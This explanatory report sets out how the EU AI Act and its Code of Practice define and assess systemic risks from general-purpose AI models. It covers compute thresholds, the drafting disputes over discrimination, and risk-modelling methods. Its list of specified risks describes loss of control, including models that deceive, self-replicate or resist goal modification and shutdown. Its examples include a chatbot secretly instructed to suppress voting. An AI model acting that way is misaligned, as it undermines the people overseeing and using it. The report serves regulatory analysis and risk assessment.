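# How the European Union assesses systemic risks from general-purpose AI and decides which are unacceptable

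## What is a systemic risk at Union level, and who assesses it?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

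That chapter was a late addition. The Act was already under negotiation when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how the talks then turned to what were called foundation or frontier models. The lawmakers settled on two layers of duties. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks at Union level". The European Commission, the Union's executive, has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026.

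The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. After the 2008 crash, EU lawmakers defined it as a risk of disruption to the financial system with serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. The standard example is a bank whose failure spreads to other banks. In the AI Act, the possible consequences are at least as broad, but the risk comes from the capabilities of a certain class of model rather than from links between many institutions. Much of the dispute over the definition stems from this difference.

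### The definition, clause by clause

Point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines systemic risk in a single sentence with three conditions.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find three ways to read "specific". On one reading, it refers to whole categories of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, and very few risks qualify because older models carry the same categories of risk. On another, it only means that the capability is present in the advanced models, and far more risks qualify, including false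 statements and discriminatory answers from an ordinary chatbot.

Hacker and colleagues settle on an intermediate reading. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so they consider a risk specific when its level is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. For example, an old model may give an attacker some help with chemical or biological weapons, and the risk becomes systemic if a new model gives much more. A risk that is equally large in old and new models would not count, however large. They dislike this result and want the law changed, but they think it follows from the text and from the Commission's guidelines.

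The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety and public security, fundamental rights or society at large. A risk can therefore be systemic before it has caused any harm.

Finally, it must be a risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which is the line of companies that build on a model. If a thousand firms put the same model into their software, a dangerous ability or a defect can spread to all thousand products. Again, a risk can meet this test before it has actually spread.

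### Union market and Union level

The law covers risks such as weapons and loss of control, but it refers to the Union market because the EU's competence is limited and it adopted these rules under Article 114 of its founding treaty, which covers the harmonisation of the internal market. Hacker and colleagues describe two readings of "Union market". The narrow one covers economic and commercial interests, while the broad one treats the market as a legal construction that includes fundamental rights. They prefer the broad reading but admit that the wording does not settle the matter. Under the narrow reading, it would be hard to cover a model that helped to corrupt an election but caused businesses no financial loss.

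The phrase "Union level" appears in the operative rules, not in the definition of systemic risk. Article 55 contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. Holistic AI's *Article 90*, a copy of the provision on expert warnings, has the words "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The phrase also appears in Article 92, on the Commission's evaluations of models, and in Article 93, on the measures it can demand afterwards. None of the 68 definitions in Article 3 as adopted was for "Union level".

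This leaves open whether severe harm confined to one member state counts. Point 65 sets no minimum number of member states, but point 61 does for a "widespread infringement". That requires harm in at least two member states other than the one where the act originated or the company is based, or the same practice occurring in at least three at once. The lawmakers could have written a similar test for systemic risk, so its absence suggests they did not want one.

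If an attacker used a model to shut down hospitals only in Portugal, the risk would still count as systemic at Union level on the most natural reading, because the model is also on sale in the other 26 member states and the method would probably work there. A harder case is harm that cannot spread to other countries, such as a manipulation campaign built around one country's referendum, in a language that few people elsewhere read. This would probably fall outside the definition on the narrow reading of "Union market". It could fall inside on the broad reading, though a lawyer would still have to explain what "at Union level" adds. The phrase may refer to the scale of the harm, or it may simply mark out which risks are the Commission's job, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle which.

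### How a model enters the regime

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^25 is ten million billion billion of them. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, not their speed, and the total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Holistic AI's *Recital 111*, a copy of one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, gives the lawmakers' reasoning. They regarded training compute as one relevant approximation of what a model can do, and recognised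 that its full range of abilities might only become clear after release.

Under Article 52, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. The provider can challenge the presumption of systemic risk by trying to show from the model's capabilities that it presents no such risk despite the compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Hacker and colleagues would go further and treat high-impact capabilities as necessary but never sufficient for systemic risk, since a very advanced model with near-perfect safeguards might pose none.

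Carey counted about twenty-five models that had passed the threshold in 2025. Compute is a rough proxy for a model's capability, and it is probably becoming less accurate, because developers can now build more capable models with the same amount of training compute and can also improve results by using more compute when the model answers. In May 2026, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* described the threshold as under review. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25.

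The other way in is designation. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a reasoned warning from its panel of scientists. It has to take account of the criteria in Annex XIII, which include:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as a listed example
- capabilities, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to
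- reach, measured through business users and end-users

The annex does not weight its criteria, and Carey points out that it is unclear whether the European Commission must consider all of them or may choose among them. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Commission has indicated that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models that underlie them, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

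Only a general-purpose model can be designated as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, qualifies. It estimates that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though this estimate is subjective and other researchers would dispute it. It puts ESM3's training compute at about 10^24 operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold but above the 10^23 given in the Commission's guidelines for a general-purpose model. However, the ability to generate language is also a criterion in those guidelines, and ESM3 generates proteins. ESM3 therefore probably wouldn't be assessed under Annex XIII, even though the annex gives its type of output as an example.

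### Counting users

Under Annex XIII, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The annex contains no threshold for ordinary end-users and no method for counting them. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, asked outside experts to work on this. The resulting proposal, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), does not bind the Commission or represent its position.

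The experts define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model. Reading an article that a model wrote does not count, because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model. Companies above some minimum size that offer a model to users would report three monthly figures: how many registered users sent it more than N requests in a period T, how many internet addresses did so where no registration is needed, and how many customers did so through a programming interface, the channel by which other software calls the model. The authority would then add up the reports, since several companies may host the same model. The experts left N and T open and expected the relevant totals to be in the millions. They rejected easier measures because download counts and search volumes do not show how many people use a model, and survey respondents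 rarely know which version they are using.

The worry behind the proposal is bias. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one political view has little effect on any one user, but the effects add up when millions use it. Röttger and colleagues concede that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but they think smaller harms of this kind are almost certainly happening already.

Point 65 requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and bias does not obviously qualify, because any reasonably capable model can be biased. The experts can rely on Recital 111, which treats significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high capability, and on the word "impact" in Article 51. But if Hacker and colleagues are right that a designated model must also present a systemic risk as defined in point 65, a hugely popular but mediocre model could meet the reach criterion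 and still not be designated. The Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms, by contrast sets a simple threshold of 45 million monthly users and does not require the platform to be advanced.

### Who does what, and in what order

Five kinds of actor share the work. The provider assesses the systemic risks of its model. A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises providers, and its acts are legally the Commission's acts. The AI Board, made up of member-state representatives, advises and assists the Commission. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts appointed in June 2026, advises the AI Office and can send it qualified alerts. National authorities police AI systems in their own countries, while the Commission supervises general-purpose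 models.

Most of the detail on how to assess a risk is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk. A provider that does not follow the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" (Holistic AI, *Article 55*), and the Commission then judges whether those means are adequate.

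Cyber offence is one of the four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. The provider first identifies it as a risk of its model, then writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen. For example, a criminal group with modest skills could use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and lock the patient records. The provider then analyses the risk by testing what the model can do and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it fixed in advance to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider adds safeguards, delays the release or does not release the model. The AI Office checks the reasoning afterwards and can investigate further.

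The company that wants to sell the model therefore makes the first judgement. Carey warns that providers may narrow systemic risk to what they can quantify and model technically. The argument for this arrangement is that the provider knows the model best and has full access to it. Whether it works depends largely on how closely the AI Office can check the provider's assessment.

### Unacceptable risk in Article 5 is something else

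The phrase "unacceptable risk" also often refers to the practices that Article 5 of the AI Act bans outright, which the European Commission calls "AI practices with unacceptable risks". Those bans have little to do with the acceptance decision just described.

In Article 5, the lawmakers themselves banned specific practices because they considered them abusive and contrary to the Union's values. The bans apply to AI systems and what people do with them, whatever the size of the underlying model. A systemic risk, by contrast, is unacceptable when the assessed risk of an otherwise lawful model exceeds the level allowed under the provider's criteria, and better safeguards may bring it back below that level.

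The line became slightly less clear when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The bans cover systems built for this purpose, as well as systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Applying the second category requires judging how much protection is enough. Hacker and colleagues had cited "nudification" by image models far from the frontier as evidence that the definition of systemic risk in point 65 is too narrow, but lawmakers addressed the problem with a ban instead of a broader definition.

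### Is the concept too open?

Carey mainly objects that the concept is indeterminate. He considers the definition of high-impact capabilities circular because it measures advanced models against the most advanced models. The numerical compute threshold does not identify which harms a provider should prevent. And because each revision draws on existing models, the rules always lag behind new ones. He concludes that the Act has made uncertainty a permanent part of the rules instead of reducing it, though he still wants these models to be regulated.

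The reply is that a precise definition would soon have become outdated. Carey's own example of fishing nets supports this. The EU once regulated mesh sizes so that small fish could escape, based on the best science of the day. Experts later came to doubt the rule because taking the large fish left a poorer genetic stock behind. Carey uses the example to show how uncertain the knowledge behind risk law can be, but it is also an argument against fixing too much in the statute. Article 51(3) addresses this problem by requiring the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when technology makes this necessary. The Commission lists the threshold among the parts of the Act that it can adapt.

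This answers reasonably well which models belong in the regime, but it is weaker on the rest. The Commission's power in Article 51(3) covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, but not the definition in Article 3. Changing the compute threshold also does not help a provider already in the regime work out how much risk is too much, and the Act gives no figure for that.

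## Which risks must be assessed, and how was that list chosen?

The Act contains no binding list of the systemic risks providers must assess. Recital 110 gives examples, including major accidents, discrimination and disinformation, but a recital explains a law and imposes no duties of its own. Lawmakers left this task to the codes of practice, which under Recital 116 should help establish a taxonomy of systemic risks at Union level.

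In practice, nine people wrote that taxonomy: the three chairs and six vice-chairs the Commission appointed to draft the Safety and Security chapter. In a joint statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they describe themselves as independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Their final text appeared in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, puts four specified risks on every signatory's list and requires the signatory to search for others. Every risk on the list then goes through the same assessment.

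### The four specified risks

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers attacks and accidents that a model enables. It includes cases where the model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or significantly increases the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

The definition of cyber offence is similar. It covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, and the chairs' examples include the automated discovery of software flaws. Both definitions focus on what a model adds to an attacker's existing abilities, so a chatbot that repeats what any chemistry textbook explains would hardly count.

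Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which can happen without a malicious user. The chairs name several possible origins, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification, and a model creating or improving other AI models on its own.

Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The chairs single out long exchanges and cases where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. The word "strategic" probably excludes a chatbot that misinforms millions of people by mistake. This is the vaguest of the four definitions, because there is no agreed test for when persuasion becomes manipulation. According to CADE's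 *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed harmful manipulation at its third meeting.

### The search for other risks

To find systemic risks, the signatory first lists risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic, then analyses their characteristics and sources, and finally identifies which are systemic.

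For the first step, Appendix 1 of the chapter lists five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These repeat the categories of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The chairs add examples that signatories must draw on, including non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Signatories must also consider past incidents and near misses, what they know about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel.

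The second step begins with three "essential characteristics", which are the three conditions of the statutory definition: a link to high-impact capabilities, impact on the Union market, and spread across the value chain. There are also six "contributing characteristics":

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities, or emerges only at the frontier
- it grows with the model's reach
- it can materialise faster than anyone can respond
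- it can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions
- the damage is permanent, or takes extraordinary effort to undo
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm

The signatory also looks at where the risk could come from. Appendix 1 lists 37 possible sources in three groups. The first is capabilities, or what a model can do, such as operate autonomously or use tools. The second is propensities, or what a model tends to do, such as hallucinate or show discriminatory bias. The third covers the model's configuration and surroundings, such as the number of users, the release strategy and how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

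In the third step, the signatory identifies the systemic risks "based on" the analysis, but the chairs do not say how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much each one counts. They call three characteristics essential, which suggests that a risk must have all of them, although they write only that these characteristics "inform" the identification.

### Large-scale discrimination as a test case

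Suppose forty vendors sell recruitment software across the Union, all built on the same advanced model, and the model rates applicants with foreign-sounding names slightly lower than others. Non-discrimination is one of the chairs' examples, so the risk goes on the initial list. Two of the essential characteristics are also easy to show, because the harm affects a fundamental right and the labour market in many countries at once, and it spreads through the value chain as the definition describes.

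It is hard to say whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because older and weaker models are biased too. On the reading that Hacker and colleagues prefer, the provider would have to ask whether the risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could become more prejudiced against it, though this concerns only one dialect in one country. A more capable model might also be better at obeying an instruction to ignore names, which would lower the risk.

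Better capabilities can also increase discrimination indirectly, even if the bias stays the same, because employers may let an advanced model make decisions that they would never have given to a weak one. One provider could call that a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, while another could say that it comes from the model's reach, which alone isn't enough to make a risk systemic.

The contributing characteristics are inconclusive. This risk clearly grows with reach. Its speed is arguable, because vendors adopt a model over months, but one update could change the scores in all forty products overnight. The harm may compound if rejection leaves an applicant with an employment gap that the next program marks down. It may also be hard to reverse, since most applicants never learn why they were rejected. The sources of risk listed in Appendix 1 include discriminatory bias, poor explainability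 and the number of business users, all of which apply here.

The chairs provided a rule for doubtful cases. Signatories should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the statutory definition. Where data are lacking, they should also apply the precautionary principle and extrapolate from current adoption rates. This favours including discrimination if more and more employers are using the model. But the rule also relies on the statutory definition, which is where the doubt arose. Two careful providers could reach opposite answers and both show that they had followed the procedure.

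### How the list changed between drafts

The chairs changed their minds about discrimination. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed six mandatory risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The manipulation category was much broader then, and included disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. The chairs published open questions alongside the list, including which criteria should make a risk systemic and what to do about sexual abuse imagery.

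In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which followed that winter, the chairs merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight" and kept large-scale illegal discrimination on the list. That left five "selected" risks. Signatories also had to consider other risks, such as privacy infringements and infrastructure failures.

This draft also explained how the chairs chose the risks. They considered the statutory definition and the nature of each risk, including its speed and irreversibility. They also considered whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a model provider can meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work has shown that at least parts of it can be assessed. These last three considerations are practical and have no basis in the statutory definition. They make sense if the aim is a code that companies can follow, but they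 favour the risks that companies and safety researchers already test for.

Discrimination stayed on the main list until the third draft, in March 2025, when the chairs moved it to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", together with privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. Signatories would consider these risks where they were reasonably foreseeable and select them only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities. Another change made risk tiers mandatory for the selected risks and optional for the rest, according to the chairs' summary quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. The same experts had applied the same statutory definition twice within a few months and reached different conclusions about discrimination.

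| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present four | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Candidate in a mandatory search |
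| Large-scale privacy harm | Optional | Mandatory to consider | Optional | Candidate in a mandatory search |

Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues quickly protested to the Commission's Executive Vice-President in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), writing that making the assessment of rights risks optional was "never the intention" of the political agreement. The eight signatories had negotiated the Act, seven for the European Parliament and Artigas for the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. Sixteen organisations and researchers, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the 5Rights Foundation, followed with *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They feared that the chairs were under huge pressure to shrink the code so that as many companies as possible would sign it.

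It is harder to trace who pressed for the narrower list. Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, but others could reach the chairs too. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and met member states and members of the European Parliament. Tech Policy Press reports that one anonymous participant described a need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. The civil-society signatories also quote the chairs as saying they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. This suggests that industry practice shaped the list, but it doesn't show that any company asked for discrimination to be taken off it.

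The final text is a compromise. The chairs dropped the optional list, made fundamental rights one of the five types of risk, and turned the search into a commitment. But they did not put discrimination back among the mandatory risks, and they kept as an essential characteristic the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The chairs defended the narrower list partly on legal grounds. In their opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that the Act had been their main guide to the code's scope. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities, so a harm that ordinary models cause just as readily does not count as systemic. The chairs also wrote in the preamble that a gap in the code would not absolve providers of their duty to assess and mitigate systemic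 risks. On this view, the code could make assessing a risk optional without narrowing providers' legal duty.

Benifei and colleagues reply that the chairs confused the question of which models are covered with the question of which risks must be assessed. They argue that high-impact capabilities help determine whether a model is covered, but that once it is, its provider must assess any systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights. They compare this with the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess a broad set of risks because of their size.

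The negotiators' reading of the text is weaker than it looks, because the condition about high-impact capabilities appears in the definition of systemic risk as well as in the rules on classifying models. When they quote that definition, they include the part about public health, safety and fundamental rights but omit the opening words about capabilities. Their memory of the negotiations matters politically, but a court would give more weight to the adopted text. Their argument that a voluntary code cannot rewrite the essential rules of a law is stronger, and the preamble concedes this. But providers use the code to show that they comply, so they may well not examine a risk that the code makes optional.

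The chairs' other argument was that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, went through these laws and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's duties for AI systems mostly apply to high-risk uses. Even there, risk management covers only the risks that the system's provider can reduce through its own design or by supplying technical information.
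- How data protection law applies to a model is still under discussion, and whether a model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside that law, depends on the individual case.
- The relevant duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and many model providers don't run one.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated gatekeepers and contains no fundamental-rights assessment.

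In the recruitment example, this would leave forty vendors responsible for a bias that none of them introduced or can remove from the model. They might not know about it, because the third draft required providers to share little about training data or bias checks with the companies that build on their models. The Center for Democracy & Technology makes a good case that the other laws leave a gap. The statutory definition also doesn't exclude risks because another law covers them. Chemical weapons attacks are already crimes in member states, and nobody proposes to drop that risk from the code for that reason.

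A more practical defence of the narrow list is that discrimination depends on how somebody uses a model. A provider can test whether its model helps to design a pathogen, but it cannot inspect every hiring process in Europe. On the other side, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards without separately certifying every vehicle built with them. The comparison works for defects in the model itself, such as a consistent bias against certain names, which a provider can measure before release. It works less well for harm caused by an employer's choices. The civil-society signatories add that engineers have already built a taxonomy of hazards for testing general-purpose models, so practicality doesn't justify leaving out the whole category.

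The list also directs limited attention toward the risks it names. Hugging Face, which hosts many openly released models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that heavy spending on some categories could leave risks with more recent evidence under-resourced. The civil-society signatories say that almost all of the companies' own safety frameworks fail to deal meaningfully with human rights or child sexual abuse material. If so, the chairs' preference for established practice carried that gap into the list.

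The four risks have a rationale beyond convenience. A successful biological attack could kill many people, and correcting the model afterwards would not undo it. Discrimination and intimate-image abuse already happen, but each case usually does less damage. Risk under the Act depends on both probability and severity, and the chairs gave more weight to severity for the mandatory list. That choice is defensible, although they never said they had made it. The list also addresses rights, since harmful manipulation explicitly covers threats to democratic processes and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics.

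Much therefore depends on how seriously providers search for risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology had objected that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had already identified, and this is still true in the final text. Independent evaluators test for the listed risks but are not asked to look for missing ones. A provider that reads "specific to high-impact capabilities" strictly can leave discrimination off its list, and no outside evaluator will then test for it under the code. The AI Office could push back without reopening the text. Signatories must take information from the Office into account when they compile their candidate risks, so it could send them evidence that bias is worse in the newest models and ask why a provider had left discrimination out.

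## How are risk scenarios built and put in order of priority?

A risk such as cyber offence is too broad to test directly. A risk scenario narrows it to one path from a model to a harm, specifying who might misuse the model, against whom, how, and with what result. Signatories of the Code of Practice must write scenarios for every systemic risk on their list, and these largely determine which tests they run. If they write no scenario for a harm, they will probably have little evidence about it when they decide whether to release the model.

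### What Measures 2.2 and 3.3 require

Measure 2.2 of the Code is a single sentence in which Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to develop an "appropriate" number of scenarios for each identified risk, at an "appropriate" level of detail. Their glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, which leaves most of the choice to the provider.

Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling, the structured process of working out the pathways by which a risk could materialise. Many people call this threat modelling, but the chairs avoided that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Signatories must build on their scenarios, take account of the information they have gathered, and use methods that are at least state of the art. In a scenario where a criminal group locks hospital records, the risk model sets out what would have to happen first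 and which of those steps the attackers could replace.

Neither measure specifies a method, a minimum number of scenarios or a way to rank them. But the rules on testing imply a minimum level of detail. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could, so the scenario has to give the attackers' skills, budget, time and tools rather than just mention "malicious actors". The rules on protecting models from theft include an example of a concrete description, in which one type of attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

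*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines two safety engineering traditions in its glossary. In deterministic safety analysis, engineers choose a bounded set of credible accidents in advance and check that the system withstands each one. In probabilistic safety analysis, they try to find as many credible accidents as possible and then estimate how likely each one is. A provider could defend a short list of scenarios under the first approach but would need a long one under the second, and either could count as an "appropriate" number.

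The Code does not require providers to keep adding scenarios until a new one no longer calls for a new test or safeguard, though that would be a sensible rule. Twenty versions of the same phishing attack add little to the first, but a scenario with no attacker may add a lot. Providers also have some reason to stop early. A new model is exempt from independent external evaluation of a risk if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older model with regard to that risk, and one condition is that the provider foresees no materially different scenario. A provider with a few vague scenarios will find it easier to conclude that the new model meets this condition.

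Providers must describe the results of their risk modelling in the report they send to the AI Office before release, together with their assumptions about how people will use the model. They must also justify their choice of methods if the Office asks. The Office can therefore challenge a list with too few scenarios, but it has to argue about what is appropriate because there is no required minimum.

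### Turning a scenario into a model of the risk

Providers usually start with threat modelling by actor, target and means. They list who might want to cause the harm, what those people would attack, and what they would need. For the hospital case, the actor could be a criminal group with five members and little experience of writing attack software. The target is record-keeping software that hospitals in several member states use. The means are a flaw in that software, a way into the hospitals' networks, and a program that encrypts the records. The provider then asks which of these means the group already has and which the model could supply.

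A fault tree works backwards from the harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it as tracing an undesired "top event" to its root causes. Here the top event is that dozens of hospitals lose access to their records for a week. Three things must all happen, so an AND gate joins them:

- the group has a working attack on the software
- it gets into the hospitals' networks
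- the hospitals' backups fail

The first of these has two causes, joined by an OR gate, because the group could get the attack from the model or buy it from another criminal. There are therefore two minimal cut sets, meaning combinations of events that are just enough to cause the harm. One consists of the model's help, network access and failed backups. The other replaces the model's help with a purchase. If such attacks are cheap to buy, blocking the model will do little to protect the hospitals. If they are rare and expensive, the crime could depend on the model's help.

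An event tree runs forwards from a single starting event, such as the model giving the group a working attack, through each safeguard in order. The provider may detect the request through its monitoring and close the account. If that fails, the software company may fix the flaw in time. If that fails too, the hospitals may restore their records from backups within hours. A long outage follows only if all three safeguards fail. The tree shows where another safeguard would help and that two of the three are outside the provider's control.

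A bow-tie diagram combines both directions. The dangerous event is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The provider adds preventive controls between the causes and the event, such as refusing to write attack code, and reactive controls between the event and its consequences, such as warning the software company. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, recommends bow ties partly because they are simple. They also make it easy to see when a plan relies entirely on prevention.

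The review recommends risk matrices more strongly. A matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each scenario goes into one cell. It's a quick way to compare a cyberattack with a pathogen, and the chairs accept a matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high" to express a risk estimate. But the cells are coarse, so two scenarios can both be rated "high" for severity even if one would cause a hundred times as many deaths. Putting numbers on the scenarios is a separate problem.

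### Choosing which scenarios come first

Good evaluations are slow and expensive, so providers have to choose which scenarios to evaluate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, finds that scenarios have become more sophisticated but that there are few systematic methods for comparing their importance. For catastrophic risks, experts often disagree about the structure of a scenario as well as the numbers in it. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods doesn't help providers much with ranking scenarios, because few established methods exist for doing so.

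Five criteria for ranking scenarios come up most often. Severity and likelihood have the firmest legal basis because they make up the Act's definition of risk. Reversibility and the model's added contribution to the risk appear in the Code. Ease of testing has no basis in the Act or the Code's final text, but it matters in practice because a team with a release date will start with the tests it already has.

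Suppose a provider has four scenarios and can fully evaluate only two before release. The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest reason to evaluate a scenario first. The last three columns add up the scores in different ways.

| Scenario | Severity | Likelihood | Added by model | Hard to reverse | Easy to test | Equal weights | Severity counts four times | Ease of testing left out |
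|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against small firms | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 19 (1st) | 25 (4th) | 14 (3rd) |
| Novices make a pathogen | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 18 (2nd) | 33 (1st) | 15 (2nd) |
| Personalised campaign swings an election | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 15 (4th) | 27 (2nd) | 13 (4th) |
| Years of slanted advice shift opinions | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 17 (3rd) | 26 (3rd) | 16 (1st) |

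The pathogen scenario ranks in the top two under every weighting, so the provider can be fairly confident in deciding to test it. The other scenario in the top two changes with each weighting. Ransomware drops from first to last when severity counts for more, and slanted advice rises from third to first when the provider ignores how hard scenarios are to test.

The ranking also depends on whether the provider adds severity and likelihood or multiplies them. If it multiplies them, as is common in risk matrices, the pathogen scores 5 and comes last, while slanted advice scores 15 and comes first. Multiplying makes a severity of 5 count two and a half times as much as a severity of 2, when the real difference could be millions of lives. A provider that uses such scores should at least try several weightings and report which results change. It could also ask experts to rank the scenarios directly.

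A provider can reasonably schedule tests by how easy they are to run. It might run an easy cyber test in the first week and start a long study of persuasion at the same time. But if it also treats scenarios as more important because they are easy to test, it will keep learning about risks it already understands and can mistake a lack of evidence about other risks for safety.

### Manipulation scenarios and the context of use

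Describing scenarios by actor, target and means works less well for manipulation, where there may be no attacker and the target may have started the conversation. At the signatories' taskforce meeting on harmful manipulation on 27 March 2026, participants worked with scenarios sorted by the context in which a person encounters the model. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, whose purpose is to ensure that the Code is applied coherently, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

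A person might meet the same model as an assistant at work, a companion in an app, or a stranger on social media who does not admit to being a machine. What the person expects, how much they disclose and how long they keep talking differ in each case. Some evidence supports sorting scenarios this way. In the abstract of a study that OpenTrain reposted, the researchers report that AI manipulation differed between domains and between the places where they tested it. They conclude that evaluators should test manipulation in the high-stakes contexts where people are likely to use the system.

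Take a free chatbot that helps people with their energy bills. An invented scenario could run as follows:

1. The model can hold long conversations in many languages and adapt its arguments to what each user has revealed.
2. A political group builds the chatbot on this model and secretly instructs it to discourage certain users from voting in the next European Parliament election.
3. People come with a practical question and get good answers, so they have no reason to suspect a political purpose.
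4. Over several weeks, the chatbot works in remarks about how little elections change, fitted to each user's own money worries.
5. The group copies the service into other member states, which costs little because the model already speaks the languages.
6. Turnout falls among the targeted voters, and the facts come out only after the new Parliament has started work.

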